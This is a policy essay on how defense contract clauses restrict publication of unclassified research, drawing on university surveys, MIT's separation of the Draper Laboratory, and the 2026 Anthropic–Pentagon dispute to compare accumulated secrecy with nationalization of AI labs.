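American universities do unclassified research for the Pentagon, sometimes under contracts that let an official decide what the researchers may publish. Many universities refuse such terms. In 2003–04 and again in 2007–08, a group of 20 universities counted the clauses they objected to and recorded how the negotiations ended. Their surveys are the best record of secrecy from defense contracts reaching unclassified research.

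### What the universities counted

The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), which deals with the terms of federal research money, organized the surveys. The 20 universities included Harvard, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and large public universities such as Penn State. For about six months in each survey, the universities reported clauses in federally funded awards that limited publication or the use of foreign researchers. The analysis left out classified contracts and research that companies funded themselves.

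The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* analyzed 138 clauses from the first survey. The 2008 follow-up of the same name, by COGR and AAU, found 180.

| Type of clause | 2003–04 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's standard disclosure clause | 47 | 44 |
| Other limits on publication | 58 | 47 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Export-control terms | not listed | 26 |
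| Other limits on access or release | 4 | 37 |
| Total | 138 | 180 |

By March 2004 the universities had settled 115 of the 138 cases in the first survey. They got the wording changed in 60, accepted it as written in 40 and refused the award in 15. In the second survey they refused 16 awards.

All but one of the universities had a formal policy against accepting limits on publication. Even so, four of them accepted the standard disclosure clause unchanged a total of 18 times, and two accounted for 16 of those. They said they had agreed reluctantly, in some cases because the clause was unlikely to hurt students or faculty on that project.

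In the first survey, universities reported how long they negotiated for better terms in 74 cases. Negotiations took more than a month in 55 of them and more than three months in 22. Students can lose a position or finish a thesis late because of such delays. A common compromise gave the sponsor 30 days to read a draft and comment, but no power to block it. But COGR and AAU reported that many universities worried about even a right to object, because they might give in to the sponsor to protect future funding.

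Universities have an interest in making this problem look large, and the surveys count clauses without comparing them with the number of awards that had none. The problem was also concentrated in a few universities. Georgia Tech, Cincinnati, MIT, Penn State and Maryland submitted 93 of the 180 reports from which the first survey drew its 138 cases, while Harvard and Stanford submitted three each. The later rise from 138 cases to 180 came almost entirely from new kinds of clauses, and COGR acknowledged in a presentation of the results that universities may simply have become better at spotting them.

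The surveys also can't show how much changed after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, because nobody had kept comparable counts before. Brickley reported in *Contract conflicts* that Duke University used to see about one government contract a year that required review of manuscripts on fundamental research. Duke reported five restrictive clauses in the roughly six months of the first survey. That suggests an increase, but the survey counted restrictive clauses of all kinds, while the earlier figure covers only contracts requiring manuscript review.

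### How a publication clause restricts who may work on a project

Universities resist these clauses partly out of principle and partly because of export law. Export rules exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so a university can usually let foreign students and faculty work on it without a license. Research loses this exemption if the university accepts a clause that lets the sponsor block publication. If the project involves controlled technology, showing the data to a foreign student then counts as a "deemed export" and may require a license.

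A case study by the AAU/COGR Task Force describes a small company that has Army funding and hires a university to help develop vehicle components. One clause forbids anyone to publish information developed under the contract without written approval. The clause doesn't mention nationality, but if the university signs, it needs export licenses for the professor in charge, who is British, and several foreign students to work on the project.

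The Commerce Department's exemption for research meant for publication covers companies as well as universities, so a frontier lab that gives the Pentagon a veto over a paper may lose the exemption for the foreign researchers on that project. The exemption doesn't cover work a lab never planned to publish, so the lab has less reason to oppose a Pentagon veto over that work.

### Terms passed down by prime contractors

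Of the 47 standard disclosure clauses in the first survey, 31 reached the university through a subcontract with the company that held the main contract (the prime contractor), rather than directly from the Pentagon. The clause requires a contractor to include "a similar requirement" in every subcontract, and a subcontractor must send its requests to publish through the prime contractor to the government's contracting officer. A professor working under a subcontract therefore needs an answer from an official with whom her university has no contract, and the company may be slow to pass on her request.

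Prime contractors also pass down terms that agencies don't put in their direct awards to universities. An Air Force clause on export-controlled data required written approval before any foreign person could see the project's equipment or technical data. No agency put it in a direct award to any of the 20 universities during the first survey, but companies put it in their subcontracts 13 times. A company may copy all the terms of its own contract into a subcontract because its lawyers don't want to judge which ones can be removed. In 2007 a National Academies committee recommended that agencies tell prime contractors they could remove restrictive terms from university subcontracts without asking permission.

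Even a willing prime contractor can't always protect a university from Pentagon restrictions. One university told its industrial partner before they bid that it could accept no limits on publication or foreign researchers. The Pentagon's award contained both. The parties spent seven months agreeing on new publication terms, and then the Pentagon told the company that no foreign nationals could work on the program. The university was central to the project, but when the report was written, it was likely to turn down the subcontract, which was worth millions of dollars.

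Sponsors can also seek new restrictions after work has begun. A university had been working for a year on a project for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), under terms it had negotiated, when the prime contractor notified it that DARPA now wanted every publication to carry a warning about possible export-controlled information. The requirement was not in that university's subcontract or in another university's, and both universities protested.

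COGR and AAU blamed some of this on frequent turnover among contracting officers, who vary in how well they understand the rules and may add restrictions to protect themselves. By 2007 restrictive terms had spread from contracts to grants, which are supposed to support a recipient's own work. One State Department grant required the university to give notice before releasing findings that could harm the public or the agency if they proved wrong. Its wording nearly matched language in a health department grant that a federal trial court had found unconstitutional in 1991, in a case brought by Stanford. The university in the survey got the wording changed.

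A frontier lab could be on either side of such a subcontract. If it supplies a model to a defense company, it may have to accept the clause, as the universities did. If it holds the main contract and hires a university to test the military version of its model, it would have to impose the clause on the university. Both cases depend on whether the main contract contains the clause.

### The Pentagon's guidance and the current rule

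On June 26, 2008, John Young, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told the military services not to restrict fundamental research except in rare cases that senior officials had approved. The AAU said the second survey's results had partly prompted his memo. A second memo followed in May 2010. The guidance treats basic research as fundamental whether a university or a company does it, but normally treats applied research as fundamental only when a university does it on campus. An AI lab that studies how to make a military customer's model more reliable would probably be doing applied research, so the guidance would help it much less than a university.

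Both memos still matter, because the disclosure clause names them in its exception for fundamental research. When the Department of War revised the purchasing rules in July 2026, it also kept the requirement that contractors pass the clause down to subcontractors. The exception requires the agency to define the project's scope with both the contractor and whoever does the research, so a university subcontractor has reason to ask to join those talks. The department made this year's changes through temporary instructions called class deviations. According to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, a formal rulemaking with public comment is to follow, and universities or labs could use it to ask for different wording.

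The surveys predate the guidance, so they can't show whether it worked. University offices still warn their staff about the clause. *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes it as part of the standard contract text at many defense agencies. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff to watch for the 1991 version, which has no research exception, and to remove it or replace it with the current one. Some contracting officers evidently still reuse old templates despite the clear policy in Washington.

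### How MIT separated its military laboratories

Refusing a clause works for research that can be done in the open. For classified work, MIT adopted a structural solution after protests in 1969 against weapons research. At the time, it ran two large military laboratories. The Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, was near the campus in Cambridge and had designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Polaris missiles. Lincoln Laboratory worked on air defense and radar at an Air Force base outside the city.

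MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel of faculty, students and others, which recommended keeping both laboratories and shifting them toward civilian work. In 1970 Johnson decided instead to keep Lincoln and give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which MIT had renamed after Draper. Much of the Draper laboratory's work was developing weapons systems for the military to deploy, and MIT no longer wanted to be responsible for that.

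The Draper Laboratory became an independent nonprofit company in July 1973. It kept its staff and military contracts, but it stayed in Cambridge, and MIT graduate students continued to do thesis research there. Lincoln Laboratory remained part of MIT, off campus and with its own security-cleared staff.

The separation satisfied neither side. Many protesters had wanted the laboratories to switch to civilian work, and they complained that the missile projects had changed owners without any of them ending. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who served on the panel, preferred to keep the work at MIT, where people could see it and try to influence it. Draper opposed the separation because he believed that his engineers and MIT's students benefited from working together on real systems.

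Chomsky's argument resembles the case for giving security clearances to an AI lab's safety researchers, except that MIT's students could publicly protest what they learned about, at least when the work was unclassified.

The separation protected the campus from classified research but not from restrictive contract clauses. Even though the first survey excluded federally funded centers such as Lincoln, MIT submitted 18 reports of such clauses, the third-highest number. Thirty years after the Draper Laboratory left, MIT still depended on officials who read contracts and were willing to refuse these clauses to keep its unclassified research open.

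### Whether an AI company could do the same

An AI company could set up a defense subsidiary modeled on MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, with its own cleared staff, offices and computers. The parent would send it finished models, and the subsidiary would adapt them for military use. Researchers at the parent would then have fewer secrets to keep, and the company would have less reason to review all their papers.

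Companies can meet physical security requirements more easily than universities can. When officials recommended security badges and secure work areas for university research, COGR objected that campuses are open and asked who would pay. Frontier labs already have badges and restricted floors to protect their trade secrets.

In other ways, this arrangement suits AI companies badly. MIT could teach physics without the Draper Laboratory's missile guidance systems, but an AI company's military and commercial products may be copies of the same model, and the same people often understand both best. The subsidiary would be separate mainly on paper if it had to consult them whenever the military version failed, but if it never did, the parent's safety team would lose what it could have learned from those failures.

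A separate company could create a new restriction. If the subsidiary is the contractor under the standard disclosure clause, the parent's safety team may count as outsiders and need the contracting officer's approval to see an unclassified bug report. A lab that chose this structure should negotiate the parent's access to such reports before signing.

Labs could more easily copy the universities' habit of refusing. A university can often refuse because the Pentagon is only one of its sponsors. The Harvard Crimson's *Closing the Open Door* reported in 1984 that defense money made up less than a quarter of Harvard's $106 million in outside research funding, and that losing all of it would not significantly reduce the total. OpenAI, at least, appears to depend even less on income from its prototype agreement.

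But a lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms can lose more than the award, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. That dispute wasn't about publication, and a lab that asked for a narrower disclosure clause might meet no resistance. Still, lab managers will remember the dispute when they decide how hard to bargain.

Labs also lack a rule that makes it routine to refuse publication vetoes. When a university's negotiator says that policy forbids her to accept one, the government official knows that she isn't just being difficult. A lab could adopt a similar policy. It would not accept a requirement for government approval to publish research it pays for itself, and it would allow a 30-day review of contract research for classified or export-controlled information. The lab could make exceptions but publish how many it made. The policy wouldn't have to exclude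 military customers. *Problematic Restrictive Clauses in Contracts, Grants and Gifts for Research* (University of California Academic Council, 2004) opposes refusing awards because of who funds them, a principle that still allows a university to reject an unacceptable term.

### Telling defense secrecy from commercial secrecy

Universities accept some secrecy for commercial sponsors. In GAO's *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*, 94.4% of 160 institutions let sponsors delay publication to check a manuscript for proprietary information. Such terms can do serious harm. In the 1990s a drug company used its contract to stop Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, from publishing a study that found cheaper thyroid drugs as good as the company's. The study did not appear until 1997. The University of California Academic Senate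 recounts that her case led California's legislature to adopt a resolution in 1996 calling on universities to refuse "gag" clauses.

Frontier labs have much stronger commercial reasons for secrecy than universities do, and they acted on those reasons before signing their current defense agreements. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training methods from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. It signed its Pentagon prototype agreement more than two years later. In April 2025, three months before Google's agreement, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish and was delaying some generative AI papers for six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its competitive position. One employee said it had also stopped a paper that made Google's Gemini model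 look less capable or less safe than its rivals.

Google was selling cloud services to the Pentagon by then, so defense work could have had some influence. But the researchers gave a commercial explanation, which is enough to account for what they described. So when a lab publishes less after signing a defense agreement, outsiders can't assume that the agreement is the cause. The lab may be protecting a product, or it may fear that a paper would help criminals.

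A lab with good records could make a better estimate by comparing teams that do defense work with teams that don't. Let D₀ and D₁ be the share of finished papers that the defense teams held back before and after the agreement, and C₀ and C₁ the same shares for the other teams. The estimated effect of the defense work is

effect = (D₁ − D₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Suppose defense teams and teams with no defense work both held back 40% of their papers before the agreement. Afterward, the defense teams hold back 55% and the others 50%. The defense teams' share rose by 15 percentage points and the other teams' share rose by 10, so the estimate is the difference of five points.

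This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the agreement. That assumption might fail if a lab assigns defense work to its cybersecurity team, whose papers would have become more sensitive anyway. The estimate will also be too low if lawyers respond to the agreement by reviewing every paper in the company. The other teams then hold back more papers too, and the subtraction removes the secrecy spillover that the lab is trying to measure.

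In 2025 the Pentagon proposed amending the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* to require public documents about research to disclose Pentagon funding. Readers could then see which published papers defense money had supported, but they still wouldn't know about papers that were never published.

The universities could count restrictions because each one was a clause in a written contract. For a comparable count, a lab would have to record why it withheld each paper when it made the decision, and separate contract terms from commercial concerns and fear of misuse. Someone outside the team should check a sample of the entries, since "commercial" is the easiest reason to give when the real one might embarrass a government customer.

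## Accumulated secrecy compared with nationalization

If the US government nationalized a frontier lab, by taking ownership or formal direction of it, officials could decide what the lab's researchers published. Secrecy by accumulation might have much the same effect without a takeover. It arises when many separate rules, contracts and precautions add up to broad secrecy that nobody decided to impose. A researcher with a finished paper might not notice the difference, but nationalization and accumulated secrecy leave different people in charge of the company and give it different ways to object.

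### What the government gets from a takeover

A government that owned a lab could set its research goals. It could tell the staff to stop improving a chatbot and build a system for tracking submarines, replace managers who objected, and decide who saw the results. It would also employ the researchers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case about Anthropic, explained that the Supreme Court lets the government restrict its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional for the general public. If the government took the lab for public use, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the owners just compensation.

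The United States has taken over an industry with Congress's support before. President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917, during the First World War, under a 1916 law. In March 1918 Congress set the owners' compensation, based on the lines' average earnings over three earlier years. The government returned the railroads in March 1920.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills without Congress's approval in order to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. At the time, the Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government requisition property under certain conditions, but government lawyers conceded that Truman hadn't met them. The steelmakers sued at once. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown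 Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave Truman the power to order it.

A president who wanted to seize an AI lab would face the same rule and would also need a great deal of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), and that money bought only part of the company.

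The table compares a takeover that Congress has authorized with the secrecy that could build up if today's rules spread through a lab.

| | Formal takeover | Accumulated secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Staff, with officials' permission | Staff, after whichever reviews apply to the author, the contract or the model |
| Who may work there | People the government accepts | Anyone the company hires, though clearances and export rules limit their projects |
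| Who sees the model | People whom officials approve | People whom the company approves, except those a rule or contract excludes |
| Who sets research goals | Officials | The company |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, who also compensate the owners | Mostly the company |
| Who answers for it | The officials in charge | Several agencies and the company, each for its own part |
| How it ends | A law, a sale or a court ruling | One rule at a time |

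Nationalizing a lab could make some things about it easier to find out. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, not private companies, so a nationalized lab's records would come under it, with the usual exemptions. The Intercept got OpenAI's contracts only because the Pentagon had copies. Government ownership also doesn't require secrecy. In 1972 the government's laboratory at Livermore published the idea of laser compression, while KMS, a private company, couldn't describe its methods.

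### Control without ownership

The AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that the US government would probably never need to nationalize a lab. They expected "soft nationalization", in which the government uses many policy tools to gain more and more control of private labs without changing who owns them.

Cheng and Katzke start from the premise that private American labs lead the field and that their models will affect the balance of military power. A government determined to keep that lead will therefore want control over the labs. But a takeover would remove the competition that American policymakers credit for the lead. The government would also have to separate labs from companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, which would fight back in court and in Congress. Cheng and Katzke reasoned that officials will keep a takeover as a last resort if they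 can meet their security aims with less drastic tools.

They listed 13 sets of tools, each running from mild to intrusive. To oversee a lab, officials might begin by asking for data and end by stationing permanent liaisons in its offices. To control who uses a model, they might first ask for a list of major customers and eventually make a government agency the only distributor.

This forecast has held up fairly well. By the end of 2026, the White House had set up reviews of unreleased models under Executive Order 14409, and the government had not taken over any frontier lab. In June, the Commerce Department picked the organizations that could use Anthropic's Mythos 5. But it was a safe forecast, because nearly anything the government does short of a takeover counts as one of the tools.

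Soft nationalization is a broader idea than accumulated secrecy. Cheng and Katzke include in it government seats on a lab's board and official approval of its executives, which would let the state steer the company. Under secrecy rules, the state can stop a lab from publishing a paper or showing a model to a foreign engineer, but it can't make the lab start a project.

Anthropic's managers still decide when to train its next model. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the start of the model's main training run from November to January to give staff time to improve security, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). He called the delay a significant concession, since the leading American labs are only a few months apart. A government that owned Anthropic and worried about Chinese competitors could have ordered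 the run to start on time, but no secrecy rule gives officials that power.

Owners also keep the profits and most of their freedom to choose customers. If a lab's managers lose interest in a classified project, or it loses money, they can let the contract expire and reassign the engineers. A nationalized lab's managers would need permission to do that.

Still, rules that only prohibit or delay work can influence what researchers choose to study. If every paper on cyberattacks waited six months for review while papers on medical advice came out in a week, researchers who wanted to build a reputation would move toward medicine. That would be a crude way to steer a lab, and it might draw people away from the subjects the government cares about most.

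### Many small decisions and no single one to challenge

In 1952 the steelmakers had to challenge only one order and sue one official. A lab under accumulated secrecy might have to contest an export license, a contract clause, a classification decision and the nondisclosure terms of a government test, in different courts and under different laws. If it had a 70% chance of winning each of five independent cases, it would have only about a 17% chance of winning all five (0.7⁵). Some restrictions would be very hard to contest. A company that signed a contract has agreed to its terms, and a researcher whose employer withholds her paper out of caution usually has no constitutional claim, because the First Amendment limits the government, not private employers.

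Anthropic's lawsuit in California shows how a small step can escape court review. In February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that eight civilian agencies had broken the law by carrying out this order. It rejected the same claim against five others, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because the record didn't show that they had reached a final decision, which a court generally needs before it can review an agency's action. Those five had also taken steps to comply, and interim steps can cut off a supplier just as effectively as a final decision while they last.

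Anthropic also invoked *Youngstown* and argued that Trump had no authority to give such an order. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected this claim because the company hadn't shown that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The claim was harder to make than the steelmakers' because Truman had seized private property, while Trump was telling his own agencies what not to use.

However, a lab can sometimes get relief from scattered rules more easily than from a takeover. A contracting officer can approve a paper without asking the president, and removing one restriction may free a project that no other rule covers.

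### What the First Amendment protects

The 2009 order on classification doesn't let officials classify research that a lab funds, produces and controls itself. Congress could try to change that with a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that such a law would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it takes place, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think classifying dangerous AI research is sound policy, so they have no reason to exaggerate the obstacles to it.

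How much First Amendment protection a lab gets depends on what it wants to release. The amendment clearly covers academic research. Mark and Scher think it probably covers commercial research too, though courts may protect that less. They expect it to cover algorithms but not model weights, partly because of a 1990s lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government license to publish an encryption program. A trial court agreed that his code was speech. Mark and Scher read the later appeal as protecting code that people read but not code that only instructs a machine, although the case left no binding precedent.

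If Mark and Scher are right about weights, a lab could publish a paper on why its model deceives users, but the government could stop it from releasing the model, which outsiders would need to check the finding. They also think courts would accept a licensing system for model releases more readily than classification of research, if companies had fair procedures for contesting a refusal. Either system would need a new act of Congress, because courts expect clear authorization before agencies take on questions of such economic and political importance.

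The First Amendment may protect labs less than this analysis suggests. The phrase "direct, immediate, and irreparable" comes from a concurring opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case that only two justices signed, so a court could apply a looser test. Eight years later, in the *Progressive* case, a judge blocked the article about the hydrogen bomb. Most importantly, the doctrine concerns bans that the government imposes. Frank Snepp lost the profits from his book because he had signed an agreement, and a lab that accepts a publication veto in a contract would find it much harder to complain of censorship. This is one reason a government might prefer contracts to a classification law.

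### What happened when Anthropic refused

A lab has really agreed to the government's terms only if it could have refused them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether a lab can refuse, although it concerned how the military could use a model rather than what the company could publish.

The military had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law was written without AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

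At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he said, he would cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies and designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government did not dispute it.

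Using the act this way would have come closer to nationalization than any secrecy rule does, because it would have forced the company to do work it had refused. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act allows this. Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The act still lets the president make companies put defense orders ahead of others, but it is unclear whether that includes dictating the terms on which a company supplies its software.

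Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump gave his order to the agencies, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In response, the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose experts had tested Claude for nuclear risk, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. Lin's ruling doesn't specify whether the stop-work orders covered the safety tests. She suspended Trump's and Hegseth's measures a month later while the case went on.

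Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the company did not fit the law at issue there, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

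The appeals court in Washington had meanwhile refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority decided that training Claude to decline certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the reason for the ban, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term and not because of Anthropic's public statements.

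Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that the government "only had to win once". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on November 18. No decision had surfaced by the end of the month.

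The government has a serious argument about operational risk. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor that can withhold or change a critical technology may endanger a mission even if it intends no sabotage. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by buying from someone else. Amodei had offered to help with the switch, and Lin's ruling left the department free to make it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, which controls the filters around its military models, even though the Pentagon has accepted similar bans in OpenAI's contracts.

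### The price of refusing

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has verified the figure. Some of the damage was outside military work. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them.

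The surviving designation applies to products that companies use to perform a federal contract. A contractor may not know whether that covers an accounting program with Claude built in, and the National Law Review predicts that some will remove Anthropic's products entirely. These contractors would be restricting themselves more than the law clearly requires, as Anthropic did in June when it shut off two models for Americans as well as foreigners.

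Anthropic kept both of its bans and control of the company. Its November listing went ahead, and the following day Michael called the company "definitely" a supply chain risk on television, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other parts of the government kept working with it on Mythos. So a lab can refuse the Pentagon if it earns most of its money elsewhere. A smaller lab that sold mainly to defense contractors might not have survived long enough to win in California.

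A lab that refused a publication veto would probably have a stronger legal position than Anthropic did, because publishing a paper doesn't change how a product works and so is hard to call manipulation. Its managers might still not want to test that position in court. In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions threatened to chill professional debate about the technology. If they are right, some researchers will say less in public even though no rule requires them to.

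### When secrecy would silence a lab as a takeover could

Several mild restrictions can hold back most of a lab's research between them. Let r₁ be the share of papers that one restriction stops, r₂ the share that another stops, and so on. If the restrictions work independently, the share of papers that still come out is

S = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that prepublication review stops 20% of a lab's papers, contract terms stop 10%, nondisclosure agreements for government tests stop 30%, and the lab's own lawyers stop 25%. If the restrictions act independently, only about 38% of the papers are published, although no single restriction stops more than 30%. More are published if the restrictions tend to stop the same papers. If the nondisclosure agreements stop every paper that the other three restrictions would stop, 70% are published.

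Accumulated secrecy could affect publication as much as a takeover only if the restrictions covered the lab's commercial models as well as its military copies. That could happen if the government tested every new model under strict nondisclosure terms, or if a lab trained its next commercial model on text from a classified one. The lab would also have to believe that refusing would do it too much harm, either because it depended on government customers or because it feared a designation like Anthropic's.

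The other leading labs would also have to accept similar terms. Otherwise a researcher could move to a competitor and publish new work there, as long as she kept the secrets she already had. Secrecy across the industry could therefore silence more people than nationalizing a single lab, whose unhappy staff could leave for the others.

Even then, the owners would keep the profits and decide what the lab worked on. They would also bear most of the losses from the secrecy, because the government owes compensation for property it takes but usually not for a paper that a company decides to withhold.

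Accumulated secrecy could also last longer than nationalization. The government returned the railroads to their owners on a single day in March 1920. A lab that wanted to publish freely again would have to get each restriction lifted separately and persuade its own lawyers to drop precautions that officials had never requested.
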